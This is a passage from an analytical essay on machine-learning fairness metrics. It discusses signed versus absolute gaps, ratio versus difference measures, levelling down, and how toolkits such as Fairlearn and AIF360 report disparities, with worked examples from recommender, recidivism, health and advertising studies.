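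Some GNN researchers still report absolute gaps, as Kariotakis and Konar did in October 2026, but it is hard to say how common this is. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) calls group fairness the most popular notion of fairness for graphs, but evaluators can also measure group fairness with a signed gap or a ratio. The team that conducted the 2022 study has since rerun some of its experiments with the signs kept and extended the four metrics to more than two groups.

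## What the absolute value removes: which group is worse off

All the fairness scores in the 2022 study of user profiling are positive because each formula takes the absolute value of a difference. For example, CatGCN's score of 0.147 on the Alibaba data means that its true positive rates for the two age groups were almost 15 percentage points apart, but it does not show which group had the lower rate. At a workshop in April 2023, Purificato and De Luca called this way of measuring fairness "hazardous".

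### The argument

Purificato and De Luca were concerned with what happens after someone finds a gap. Their argument has four steps:

1. To design a remedy for the disadvantaged group, people need to know which group that is.
2. An absolute gap is the same whichever group is at a disadvantage.
3. Studies often report the gap without the two rates it came from.
4. So readers of those studies cannot use the result to choose a remedy.

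The second step is simple arithmetic. It is less obvious that choosing a remedy requires knowing the direction of a gap, or that studies usually leave out the group rates. The claim about group rates, which is the third step, is only implicit, but the argument fails without it, since anyone who can see both rates can see which is lower.

Some remedies work without the direction of the gap. The main training method of Zafar and colleagues limits the gap on both sides of zero, so a developer can use it without knowing which group suffers more errors. Their simpler method retrains the classifier with heavier penalties for mistakes about the worse-off group, and it needs the sign of the gap to identify that group. If group 0's false positive rate (FPR) minus group 1's is positive, the method penalises false positives in group 0 more heavily; otherwise, it does so for group 1. Choosing the wrong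 group would tend to widen the gap. Purificato and De Luca wrote about "tailored" interventions, and their first step is right for remedies of this kind.

Unsigned measures are common. Yeh and colleagues name the absolute difference as one of two usual ways to measure unfairness. The other, the ratio, is also the same whichever group has the smaller rate, so switching to it would not answer the criticism. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) defines its gaps in selection rates and TPRs as the largest absolute difference between any two groups. The 2022 study reported only the gaps, but a paper can define its metrics this way and still print each group's rates, so it is hard to say how often readers don't see those rates.

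A developer who has the model's predictions can recalculate the rates in minutes to see which group is worse off, but a regulator or a customer may have only the published absolute gap.

### The 2022 experiments with signs

The 2022 team had published its code, so the researchers tested the criticism by rerunning the same experiments without taking absolute values. Each gap below is the rate for age group 0 minus the rate for age group 1, and the number after the ± sign is the variation between runs.

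| Data and model | Equal opportunity (TPRs) | Statistical parity (selection rates) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, CatGCN | +0.139 ± 0.074 | −0.045 ± 0.021 |
| Alibaba, RHGN | −0.133 ± 0.086 | +0.019 ± 0.012 |
| JD, CatGCN | −0.052 ± 0.016 | +0.033 ± 0.013 |
| JD, RHGN | −0.042 ± 0.017 | +0.009 ± 0.007 |

On the Alibaba data, CatGCN and RHGN have TPR gaps of nearly the same size, but CatGCN more often missed people in group 1, while RHGN more often missed people in group 0. If a developer reduced CatGCN's gap by giving extra weight to its mistakes about group 1, training RHGN with the same weights would probably widen RHGN's gap.

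Absolute gaps also hide how much changes when a company replaces one model with the other. In the original results, RHGN's TPR gap on the Alibaba data was 0.014 smaller than CatGCN's. With signs included, the gap moves from +0.139 to −0.133, a change of 0.272. Six years before the workshop paper, *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) addressed this problem by subtracting one model's signed gap from the other's, because two gaps can differ in sign without differing much in size.

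Which group is worse off depends on the metric as well as the model. In all four rows, the selection-rate gap and the TPR gap have opposite signs. Among the Alibaba users, CatGCN put group 0 in the positive class less often than group 1, but it correctly identified a larger share of the actual positives in group 0. If a positive prediction were a benefit, group 0 would be worse off by statistical parity and group 1 by equal opportunity.

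Two groups can have equal selection rates but different TPRs because selection rates also count false positives and depend on base rates. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, prove that two groups with equal selection rates can have any TPR gap from −1 to 1. In the extreme case, half of each group is positive, and the classifier selects all the positives in group 0 and all the negatives in group 1. Both selection rates are 0.50, but the TPR is 1 for group 0 and 0 for group 1.

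CatGCN and RHGN have the same signs on both metrics in the JD data, so only the Alibaba data support the claim that the disadvantaged group changes from model to model. In the Alibaba data, the variation between runs is more than half the size of each TPR gap, so the directions of these gaps are less certain than the averages suggest.

Even with the signs, it is hard to tell which users were worse off. The ages in Alibaba's two groups are unknown. For JD, Purificato's thesis puts 67% of the users in group 1, while the 2024 article by Purificato and colleagues puts 67% in group 0, so a minus sign could refer to either age group. The researchers could have avoided this problem by printing one rate labelled "under 35" and another labelled "over 35".

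### Averaging before or after removing the sign

The 2022 study ran each fairness experiment ten times and averaged the absolute gaps, which can give a different result from averaging the signed gaps and then removing the sign. For example, if two runs have TPR gaps of +0.10 and −0.06, the average of the absolute gaps is 0.08, while the absolute value of the average signed gap is 0.02.

The average absolute gap, 0.08, is the typical distance between the groups in a single trained model, which is what users of that model would experience. The average signed gap, +0.02, measures whether the training procedure tends to favour one group. If the sign of the gap varies at random between training runs, individual models can have large gaps even though the procedure does not consistently favour either group. The average absolute gap can then be large while the average signed gap is near zero, because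 positive and negative gaps cancel.

The average absolute gap is always at least as large as the absolute value of the average signed gap, and the two are equal only if no runs have opposite signs. For CatGCN's TPRs on the Alibaba data, the first is 0.147 and the second is 0.139, which is consistent with a few runs having the opposite sign. On the JD data they are 0.050 and 0.052, which would be impossible if both came from the same runs. The signed results must therefore come from new runs, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain the Alibaba difference.

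### When the sign predicts what a remedy will do

Zafar and colleagues kept the sign in their 2017 experiments, always subtracting group 1's error rate from group 0's, so the sign shows which group had the higher rate. Two of their artificial datasets illustrate this. Each has 10,000 people, divided equally among the four combinations of group and true class.

In one dataset, an ordinary classifier had a higher FPR for group 1 (0.30 against 0.14) but a higher false negative rate (FNR) for group 0 (0.31 against 0.12). The two gaps had opposite signs because the classifier erred toward the positive class for group 1 and toward the negative class for group 0. In the other dataset, group 0 had both the higher FPR (0.33 against 0.08) and the higher FNR (0.26 against 0.12), so the signs matched. Zafar and colleagues note that this can happen when one group is harder to classify.

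They then trained classifiers with limits on the FPR gap, the FNR gap or both:

| Dataset | Constraint | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite signs | None | 0.78 | −0.16 | +0.19 |
| Opposite signs | FPR, FNR or both | 0.75 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Matching signs | None | 0.80 | +0.25 | +0.14 |
| Matching signs | FPR | 0.77 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| Matching signs | FNR | 0.77 | +0.55 | +0.04 |
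| Matching signs | Both | 0.69 | −0.01 | +0.06 |

When the two gaps had opposite signs, constraining either error rate almost eliminated both, because of how Zafar and colleagues built the data. Each person has two features, and the second is on average three units higher in group 1 than in group 0, in both true classes. An ordinary classifier uses that feature, so it is more likely to label people in group 1 positive, whatever their true class. A classifier that used only the first feature would misclassify about 25% of each class in each group, so both gaps would be zero. The constrained classifiers had an accuracy of 0.75, which suggests that they came close to this solution.

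When the two gaps had the same sign, fixing one made the other worse. To reduce group 0's false negatives, training moved the boundary so that more of the group fell on the positive side. This also turned many of its true negatives into false positives, and the FPR gap rose from 0.25 to 0.55. Constraining both rates removed most of both gaps but reduced accuracy by 11 points.

Without the signs, the original gaps are 0.16 and 0.19 in one dataset and 0.25 and 0.14 in the other. Those numbers don't show that constraining the FNR would almost fix the first classifier but more than double the FPR gap of the second. The signs hint at these effects but don't guarantee them. Zafar and colleagues say only that constraining one error rate can "potentially" help or harm the other, depending on the data. Their COMPAS results fit the pattern, since the FPR and FNR gaps had opposite signs and constraining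 either one reduced both.

A remedy can also overshoot. When Zafar and colleagues used their simpler method to equalise both error rates in the matching-signs data, the FPR gap went from +0.25 to −0.43 and accuracy fell to 0.38. The excess of false positives had moved from group 0 to group 1, but a reader given only absolute values would see the gap grow from 0.25 to 0.43 and could think the original problem had got worse.

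Rivas and Frank found that a fairness constraint reversed which group was worse off. They trained a small neural network to predict which people in a standard dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, slightly altering every training input to make the model harder to fool. Without a fairness constraint, the model's TPR was 8.74 percentage points higher for men than for women. When they limited the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities, the TPR became 8.70 points higher for women. The absolute gap shrank by only 0.04 points, so judging by that gap alone, the constraint would seem to have had almost no effect on equal opportunity.

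The gap reversed because men's TPR fell by 11.20 points and women's rose by 6.23, so women gained 17.43 points relative to men. Rivas and Frank prove that the sign changes exactly when this relative gain is larger than the original gap. Men were still more likely than women to be predicted high earners overall, but the constraint had reduced that difference from 18 points to about 10.

The close match between 8.74 and 8.70 is a coincidence, since each is an average of three runs that varied by about five points. The reversal also occurred when the network was tested on altered inputs, where the tightest constraint produced a TPR gap of 22.5 points in women's favour.

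### Testing against a tolerance

A defender of absolute gaps could reply that an evaluator often only needs to know whether two groups are close enough. For that purpose, gaps of +0.12 and −0.12 are equally far from equality, and a test should give the same result for both. Zafar and colleagues take the same approach, with a constraint that allows equal departures from zero in either direction.

This is a good reason to ignore the sign when deciding whether a model passes, but not to omit it from a report. Holistic AI's *Binary Classification*, the documentation for a model-testing library, gives a signed formula for the TPR gap and a "fair area" from −0.1 to 0.1. This is the same as requiring an absolute gap of at most 0.1, but if a model fails, the sign shows which group to help.

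A symmetric test also treats a gap as equally serious whichever group is worse off. Someone might reasonably want a stricter limit for a gap that adds to an existing disadvantage, and would need the gap's sign to apply it. Rivas and Frank's network would pass Holistic AI's test both before and after the constraint, but an evaluator particularly worried about women's chances would want to know that the two results differed.

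### Signed gaps that cancel

A more technical reply is that absolute values prevent differences from cancelling. AIF360, the current documentation of IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, includes a metric called the average odds difference, which is the average of the signed FPR gap and the signed TPR gap. In the dataset with matching signs, the FNR gap of +0.14 becomes a TPR gap of −0.14, so the average odds difference is:

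(0.25 − 0.14) / 2 = 0.055

This would pass a tolerance of 0.1, although group 0 is worse off on both error rates by more than that. AIF360 also has a version that takes absolute values before averaging:

(0.25 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.195

In the dataset where the FPR and FNR gaps have opposite signs, the FPR and TPR gaps are both negative (−0.16 and −0.19), so they don't cancel when averaged. The signed average is −0.175 and the absolute version is 0.175. The FPR and TPR gaps cancel in the signed average for the other classifier, which is arguably worse because it makes more mistakes of both kinds about the same group.

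Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for the Jurity library, defines average odds with the TPR part of the formula reversed, so that both parts measure errors. This formula gives 0.195 for the dataset with matching signs, but only 0.015 for the other dataset, where the gaps now cancel. Two toolkits therefore use nearly the same name for measures whose gaps cancel in opposite cases.

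Signed gaps from different error rates can cancel when averaged. This is a strong objection to averaging them, but it does not apply to reporting the signed FPR and TPR gaps separately. If an evaluator has to combine the gaps into one score, taking absolute values first is safer, as long as the two signed gaps appear alongside the score.

### Deciding which outcome is good

The sign of a gap shows which group has the higher rate, but it shows which group is worse off only if someone has decided whether a high rate is good or bad. The error rates and base rates that Zafar and colleagues report imply that their unconstrained COMPAS classifier predicted reoffending for about 53% of black defendants and 26% of white defendants. The gap (black minus white) is +0.27 if reoffending is the positive class and −0.27 if not reoffending is.

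A higher error rate can also hurt or help a group, depending on the task. In the online shop, a false negative is a customer who misses out on offers, whereas in the COMPAS data it is a defendant who reoffended but who the classifier predicted would not. Zafar and colleagues therefore describe the higher false negative rate for white defendants as a relative advantage.

This also weakens one reading of the Alibaba results, because the models predicted gender and neither label is a benefit. CatGCN's selection-rate gap of −0.045 means that it gave one gender label to group 0 slightly less often, which does not by itself make anyone worse off. The TPR gap does identify an age group in which the model misgenders more people of one gender. So although the two metrics have opposite signs, they do not clearly identify two different disadvantaged groups. (In the later experiments on spending, it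 is debatable whether a "high spender" label benefits the user.)

*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), which examines decisions made by groups of language models, deals with the ambiguity by defining every metric so that a positive gap means a greater burden on the comparison group. For a favourable outcome such as being hired, it subtracts the comparison group's average from the reference group's. For a harmful outcome, it subtracts in the opposite order.

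Conventions like this only work if people apply them consistently. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced the IBM toolkit, subtracts the privileged group's rate of favourable outcomes from the unprivileged group's, so a result below zero means the privileged group benefits more. IBM's documentation for another product, *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics*, says a result below zero means higher benefits for the monitored group, its name for the group that may be at a disadvantage. But it also describes the metric as the difference between the monitored and reference groups. If that means the monitored rate minus the reference rate, a negative result should mean lower benefits for the monitored group. One of these statements is probably a mistake, and a user who trusted the wrong one could try to help the group that was already better off.

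An absolute gap avoids that error because it does not show which group has the higher rate. However, anyone who wants to help the disadvantaged group must decide which outcome is good before choosing a remedy, so leaving out the sign only postpones that decision. Labelling each group's rate avoids confusion about the order of subtraction, but readers still have to judge which outcome is better.

### What Fairlearn and AIF360 return

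The most convenient functions in the two toolkits handle the direction of a gap differently. AIF360's statistical parity difference and average odds difference are both signed. The user must first specify the privileged and unprivileged groups, and the favourable label is defined in the dataset's setup. For the COMPAS data, the 2018 paper treats women and white defendants as the privileged groups and "did not recidivate" as the favourable label.

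By default, Fairlearn calculates demographic parity difference as the largest selection rate minus the smallest, so users don't have to specify a privileged group. This makes sense for more than two groups, where a single plus or minus sign would have no obvious meaning. But the function returns only that number, without identifying which groups had the highest and lowest rates.

The equalized odds difference leaves out more. Fairlearn calculates the largest gap in TPRs and the largest gap in FPRs, then returns whichever is larger. Its user guide applies the function to 18 made-up predictions for groups a, b and c, and the result is 1.0. That is the largest possible gap, but the number does not show which error rate or which groups produced it. The individual predictions give these rates:

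| Group | Selection rate | TPR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The 1.0 is the FPR gap between groups a and b. Group a has only two people who are actually negative, and the classifier selected both. Group b has one, and the classifier did not select that person. The largest TPR gap is 0.20, between groups b and c.

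Fairlearn users can get the separate rates with little extra work. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a set of teaching materials, demonstrates Fairlearn's MetricFrame tool, which lists each group's rate and can calculate the difference and ratio from the same data. A researcher who uses it can see the direction of every gap before deciding what to publish.

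## What a gap leaves out: how high or low the rates are

A signed gap shows which group has the higher rate, but not how high either rate is. On the Alibaba data, CatGCN's true positive rate (TPR) was about 0.14 higher for one age group than for the other. Rates of 0.94 and 0.80 would produce that gap, and so would rates of 0.24 and 0.10. With the first pair, the model would correctly identify most people in the positive class in both groups, but with the second it would miss most of them.

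The level of the rates affects how serious a gap is, which is why some researchers prefer ratios to differences. It also affects whether a smaller gap is an improvement, because a developer can close a gap by making the classifier worse for everyone.

### Small differences and large ratios

*Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical model that predicts reoffending with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.02 for black defendants and 0.01 for white defendants. The difference is 0.01, which sounds negligible. The ratio is 0.50, so a black defendant who would not reoffend is twice as likely as a white one to be wrongly predicted to reoffend.

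To put the two measures on the same scale, Yeh and colleagues subtract the ratio from one, so that zero means equality for both. The result, which can be called the ratio gap, has a simple connection with the absolute gap:

ratio gap = 1 − (smaller rate / larger rate) = absolute gap / larger rate

In the example, the ratio gap is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.50. The ratio gap is always at least as large as the absolute gap, because it is the absolute gap divided by the larger rate, which can't be above 1.

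It follows that a classifier whose ratio gap is within a tolerance T also has an absolute gap within T, and within any looser tolerance. (The paper mistakenly has "any tolerance of T or less". Rates of 1.00 and 0.90 are a counterexample, since both gaps are 0.10, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05.) But an absolute gap within T doesn't guarantee a ratio gap within T. For example, FPRs of 0.10 and 0 have an absolute gap of 0.10 but a ratio gap of 1, the largest possible.

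How far the measures can diverge depends on the range of the rates. If both rates lie between a and b, the ratio gap is smallest when the larger rate is b, and largest when the smaller rate is a. For an absolute gap of 0.05, the limits are:

| Both rates lie between | Smallest ratio gap | Largest ratio gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 and 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.60 = 0.08 |
| 0.01 and 0.41 | 0.05 / 0.41 = 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.06 = 0.83 |

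The absolute gap between two groups' rates gives a good idea of their ratio, and vice versa, when the rates are high, but when they are low, a gap of 0.05 could mean that one group's rate is slightly higher than the other's or six times as high (0.06 against 0.01).

The overall rate can determine the result of a test in advance. Suppose two groups contain equal numbers of people whose true label is negative, and the overall FPR is 0.015. The absolute gap cannot exceed 0.03, even if every false positive is in one group, so the classifier must pass a tolerance of 0.1. Ratios have the same weakness when rates are high. If two groups contain equal numbers of people whose true label is positive, and the overall TPR is 0.90, the ratio cannot fall below 0.80, so the classifier must pass a four-fifths threshold. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) found limits of this kind in *Using relative and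 absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, which compared child mortality and health care between rich and poor people in 43 countries.

### What happens in trained models

Yeh and colleagues tested the measures on two datasets. In COMPAS, the groups were black and white defendants. In LIAR, a collection of statements labeled by whether each was a lie, the groups were Democratic and Republican speakers. For each setting, the researchers drew 1.5 million sets of random parameters for a simple classifier and calculated both gaps for each set.

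For overall accuracy, the difference and the ratio gap were almost proportional because all the accuracies were between 0.3 and 0.7. The FPR and the false negative rate (FNR) ranged from 0 to 1, so the same difference could correspond to very different ratios. When the researchers removed race or party from the inputs, along with features that could stand in for them, the differences became much smaller, but the ratio gaps still ranged from 0 to 1. A limit on the difference may therefore achieve little, because many models would meet it anyway.

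Most random classifiers are bad, so this experiment shows which combinations are possible but not how often normal training produces them. Yeh and colleagues also trained models in two ways. One method used a loss that included a penalty for the gap. Penalising the difference produced nearly the same models as penalising the ratio gap. The ratio gap is the difference divided by the larger rate, so switching between them amounts to changing the weight of the penalty.

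The choice of measure mattered for the other method, a Seldonian algorithm, which looks for a model that meets a limit on the gap with high confidence. When the algorithm limited the difference in FNRs on the COMPAS data, the models' ratio gaps varied widely. When it limited the ratio instead, the two gaps tracked each other closely. For FPRs, the models trained on the ratio had a smaller ratio gap for a given difference. By the equation above, the larger of their two FPRs must have been higher, so training on the ratio seems to have allowed more false positives in at least one group.

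Yeh and colleagues advise researchers to prefer the ratio unless the application gives a reason not to, especially when rates are close to zero, and ideally to report both measures. They asked five research teams why they had used the difference during training, and all five had simply followed earlier work.

Reporting both the gap and the ratio is sound advice. The case for preferring the ratio is weaker, because it depends partly on the ratio being stricter at the same numerical tolerance, and the two measures don't have to use the same tolerance. For example, TPRs of 0.95 and 0.80 differ by 0.15, which fails a gap tolerance of 0.1, but their ratio is 0.84, which passes a four-fifths threshold.

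### Restating the outcome

In the police-stop example, counting the people left alone instead of the people stopped changed the ratio but not the difference. The change in the ratio is especially misleading when errors are rare. If an evaluator of the reoffending model compares correct clearances instead of false positives, the rates are 0.98 and 0.99, and the ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.99, which looks like near-perfect equality.

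*Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* makes the same point about illness, where the size of a relative inequality depends on whether analysts count the people who have a disease or the people who don't. In machine learning, the problem affects equal opportunity, one of the most common metrics. Yeh and colleagues measure it with the FNR, while most researchers use the TPR. FNRs of 0.05 and 0.10 have a ratio of 0.50, but the corresponding TPRs, 0.95 and 0.90, have a ratio of 0.95. The same classifier would therefore fail a four-fifths threshold if the ratio used FNRs but pass if it used TPRs.

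Ratios are also unstable when the rates are near zero. Suppose each group has 200 people who would not reoffend, and a model wrongly flags four in one group and two in the other. The ratio of the FPRs is 0.50. One more mistake in the second group would raise it to 0.75 and one fewer would lower it to 0.25, while the absolute gap would change by only 0.005. If one group has no false positives, the ratio is zero whether the other group's FPR is 0.001 or 0.9.

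Researchers disagree about whether to measure disparities with ratios or differences. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends against ratios because they are sensitive to imbalances in the data and "may easily be misleading". It prefers a normalised difference, which adjusts for such imbalances. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues that the absolute difference "systematically under-penalizes" disparities when the harm is rare. It also points out that many regulations use ratios and that epidemiologists routinely use them to compare risks.

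An evaluator can partly avoid the restatement problem by always taking the ratio of the harmful outcome. If the harm is being wrongly flagged, the evaluator compares the groups' FPRs, not their rates of correct clearance. However, the number of people harmed also matters. Among 10,000 people in each group who would not reoffend, FPRs of 0.02 and 0.01 mean 100 extra false positives in the worse-off group, while FPRs of 0.20 and 0.10 mean 1,000 extra. The ratio is 2 in both cases, so an evaluator who reported only the ratio would treat them as equally serious.

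### The same argument about health

Epidemiologists have also disagreed over whether to measure inequality by differences or ratios, and the choice can change whether an inequality appears to shrink or grow. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King et al., 2010) compares deaths from prostate cancer among black and white men in the United States. Between 1990 and 2005, the difference between the two death rates fell by 26%, from 42.3 to 31.3 per 100,000, while the ratio of the black rate to the white rate rose from 2.18 to 2.38. The ratio rose because the death rate fell by 36% for white men but only 31% for black men.

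Harper and colleagues illustrate the risk of relying on the ratio by imagining a treatment that reduces prostate cancer death rates to 2.2 for black men and 1.0 for white men. The ratio would be slightly worse than in 1990, even though almost no one would die of the disease.

Their figures on obesity show the reverse. Among American men with less education, obesity rose from 13.8% in the late 1970s to 24.1% in 1988–94, while among more educated men it rose from 8.6% to 17.1%. The difference grew from 5.2 to 7.0 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41. Measured by the ratio, inequality declined while both groups became less healthy.

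The ratio can lead to the opposite conclusion if the outcome is not being obese. The shares of men who were not obese were 86.2% and 91.4% at first and 75.9% and 82.9% later, so the ratio of the smaller share to the larger fell from 0.94 to 0.92. By this measure inequality had grown, although the ratio of obesity rates showed that it had shrunk. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* therefore treats the choice between the two forms of the outcome as a value judgement, in addition to the choice between relative and absolute measures.

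Harper and colleagues argue that using the ratio alone implies a strict egalitarian view, in which only equality matters and the overall level of health does not. They think that adding the difference allows for other considerations. This is only partly true, because a difference on its own doesn't show how high or low the rates are either. If 20 more people per 100,000 died in both groups, the difference would stay the same. Their recommendation to use several measures and explain the values behind them is safer, but *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* notes that many studies still report only relative inequality.

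With more than two groups, the choice of reference point can also affect whether inequality appears to rise or fall. Harper and colleagues give an example of four equally large groups with smoking rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%. If the third group's rate rises to 40%, the average relative distance from the lowest rate grows by 11%, but the average relative distance from the population mean shrinks by 7%. Someone who used the population mean would therefore record the increase in smoking as progress towards equality.

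### Closing a gap by making everyone worse off

Suppose a cancer-screening model has a TPR of 0.90 for one group and 0.70 for another, and each group includes 1,000 people with cancer. The model misses 400 of these 2,000 people. A developer then adjusts it until both TPRs are 0.60. The absolute gap is now zero and the ratio is 1, so the model is perfectly fair by either measure, but it misses 800 of the 2,000.

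This is an extreme form of levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that fairness research makes such results likely because it usually aims to shrink the gap between groups while losing as little accuracy as possible. A gap measures only the distance between groups, so minimising it does not favour helping the worse-off group over harming the better-off one. Reporting only the gap then hides who was made worse off to reduce it. Mittelstadt and colleagues also use cancer screening as an example, and they observed levelling down when they ran fairness methods from Fairlearn and AIF360.

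A ratio also leaves out how high or low the rates are, and for error rates it can improve when the model gets worse for both groups. If a model's false positive rates rise from 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.10 and 0.09, the difference stays at 0.01, but the ratio improves from 0.50 to 0.90. The model looks fairer by the ratio, even though it wrongly flags another 8% of the actual negatives in each group.

Equalized odds can force levelling down because it requires all groups to have the same TPR and FPR. At any given FPR, the highest TPR a group can have depends on how well the model distinguishes that group's positives from its negatives. The shared rates can therefore be no better than the model can achieve for the group it predicts worst. Unless the predictions for that group improve, the predictions for the other groups have to get worse.

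Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested separate thresholds for each group, set to satisfy equalized odds as Hardt and colleagues proposed, on four prediction tasks from US census survey data. Overall accuracy and the lowest accuracy for any combination of race and sex both fell by 13.3 percentage points.

Part of that loss came from changing how often the model predicted the positive class. Measured by balanced accuracy, the average of a group's TPR and true negative rate, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off subgroup. Tomar also followed each subgroup separately and, after allowing for variation between repeated runs of the same audit, found no clear sign that the harm fell on one of them. He concludes that the thresholds made the model worse for everyone by a similar amount. An auditor would probably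 have rejected most of these models, though, because accuracy stayed within one point of the original in only 1.7% of the cases where the thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap.

### Two cases outside the benchmarks

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six fairness methods on records from a public college in Ontario. The college's model predicts which students will succeed, and advisers contact the rest. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom nobody contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time.

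One method reduced the difference between women's and men's FPRs from 0.155 to 0.103 and improved the ratio from 0.72 to 0.88. But the FPR rose from 0.56 to 0.84 for women and from 0.41 to 0.73 for men, so the model that looks fairer would overlook most struggling students in both groups.

Another method set a separate threshold for each age group so that about half of its members would receive a positive prediction:

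| Age | Selection rate before / after | TPR before / after | FPR before / after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25 | 0.79 / 0.48 | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.43 / 0.12 |
| 25 to 35 | 0.92 / 0.50 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.13 |
| Over 35 | 0.91 / 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.16 |

The largest gap in selection rates fell from 13 points to less than two, while the TPR dropped by at least 30 points in every group. The FPR fell too, so far fewer struggling students went unnoticed, and the change was not simply levelling down. That improvement could justify the extra false alarms if advisers could contact every student on their lists, but the college can contact perhaps 8% to 25% of its students, and the adjusted model would list half of all students. The researchers chose the target rate of one half, and a higher target would have lowered the TPR less. McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for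 cases where the metrics on a college's dashboard converge but the mistakes that affect students and advisers stay the same or get worse.

Meta's advertising system is a larger example. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts. Its new system compares each group's share of the times an advert appeared with the share expected from the people eligible to see it. It adds up the absolute differences, halves the total, and adjusts Meta's bids to reduce the result.

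Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that this measure can be zero even when access is unequal. If the expected shares of men and women are equal, showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman meets the target exactly. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, with the system on for one advert in each pair. In the tests by race, the system reduced the disparity from above 10% to below 10% every time. But across all the pairs, it reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%.

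Imana and colleagues took a hair-product advert that usually went mostly to Black women and compared its reach by race or gender in six pairs of copies. In four pairs, both groups saw the advert less often when the system was on. Six pairs is a small sample, and competition from other advertisers may explain some of the variation because the two copies in each pair went to different audiences.

Meta could have reduced the disparity without this loss. When Imana and colleagues split the same $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate campaign for each, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. In the advertising simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, equality constraints also led to levelling down, but holding the total number of impressions fixed prevented it.

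### Is levelling down ever justified?

Philosophers have used levelling down as an objection to egalitarianism since at least the 1990s. Derek Parfit asked how making some people worse off and nobody better off could be better in any respect. An egalitarian who thinks equality is valuable in itself seems committed to saying that the model with two TPRs of 0.60 is an improvement in at least one respect.

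A pluralist egalitarian can accept that and still reject the model, because they value other things besides equality and do not think a small gain in equality outweighs 400 more missed cancers. Only a strict egalitarian, who values nothing but equality, would have to prefer the adjusted model. Mittelstadt and colleagues think fairness research has become strictly egalitarian by default, because researchers minimise the gap without asking what reducing it is worth. They accept that levelling down may sometimes be justified, but say researchers do not collect or report the evidence needed to justify it.

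Other egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from unjust treatment. They can condemn a hospital for neglecting one group when it built its model, yet not believe that giving everyone else worse care would correct the injustice.

A more modest defence of gap measures is that they are meant to measure fairness, not quality, and a bad model can be fair. Some survey evidence fits this. Tong and colleagues showed participants pairs of scenarios with the same accuracy gap between racial groups but different overall accuracies, and the overall accuracy had almost no effect on fairness ratings. This supports reporting the gap separately from the level of performance, but not choosing a model by the gap alone.

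A loss to one group can help the other if the classifier distributes something in fixed supply. Missing more cancers in the better-served group does not help the other group. But if an online shop has a fixed number of premium offers, withdrawing some from group A makes them available to group B. Lowering group A's rate then redistributes the offers, so the objection to levelling down does not apply.

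### Minimum rates and worst-off groups

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" with minimum rate constraints, which set a floor for every group's rate instead of limiting the gap between groups. With a TPR floor of 0.80, the developer of the screening model would have to raise the second group's rate from 0.70 to 0.80 but could leave the first group's at 0.90, so a gap of 0.10 would remain. The developer could reach the floor by collecting better data or by lowering the cutoff for the second group, which would produce more false alarms.

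A floor on one rate is not enough by itself, because a model that sends everyone for further tests has a TPR of 1 in every group. The floor has to be combined with another constraint, such as a ceiling on the FPR or on the total number of tests. Someone also has to decide how high the floor should be, which requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Zero is an obvious target for a gap, but choosing it doesn't replace that judgement, because the gap can be zero with any amount of harm.

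A developer can instead try to make the lowest group rate as high as possible. By this standard, the original screening model, with a lowest TPR of 0.70, is better than the one with two rates of 0.60. But the standard ignores every rate above the lowest, so TPRs of 0.99 and 0.70 score the same as 0.70 and 0.70. Tomar adds that an intervention may change which group is worst off. In 73% of the cases where equalized-odds thresholds had narrowed a race or sex gap but left a subgroup worse off, a different combination of race and sex had the lowest accuracy afterwards. Much of that was noise, since rerunning the audit alone changed the worst-off subgroup 58% of the time. An auditor who reports the lowest rate therefore needs to say which group has it.

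In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a developer chooses the most equal model among those that leave no group below a baseline set for that group. If the baselines are the groups' current rates, levelling down becomes impossible. This seems right in cancer screening, but it is harder to defend where the current rates result from how groups were treated in the past, or where the supply is fixed. In the shop, protecting each group's current rate would also protect group A's advantage.

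## Merged groups and small samples

A gap compares two groups, but age has many values, so evaluators often merge age bands before measuring it. Merging can hide a badly served group inside a larger one. Keeping the bands separate avoids this but leaves fewer people in each, and chance differences between small groups can look like unfairness.

### Seven age groups reduced to two

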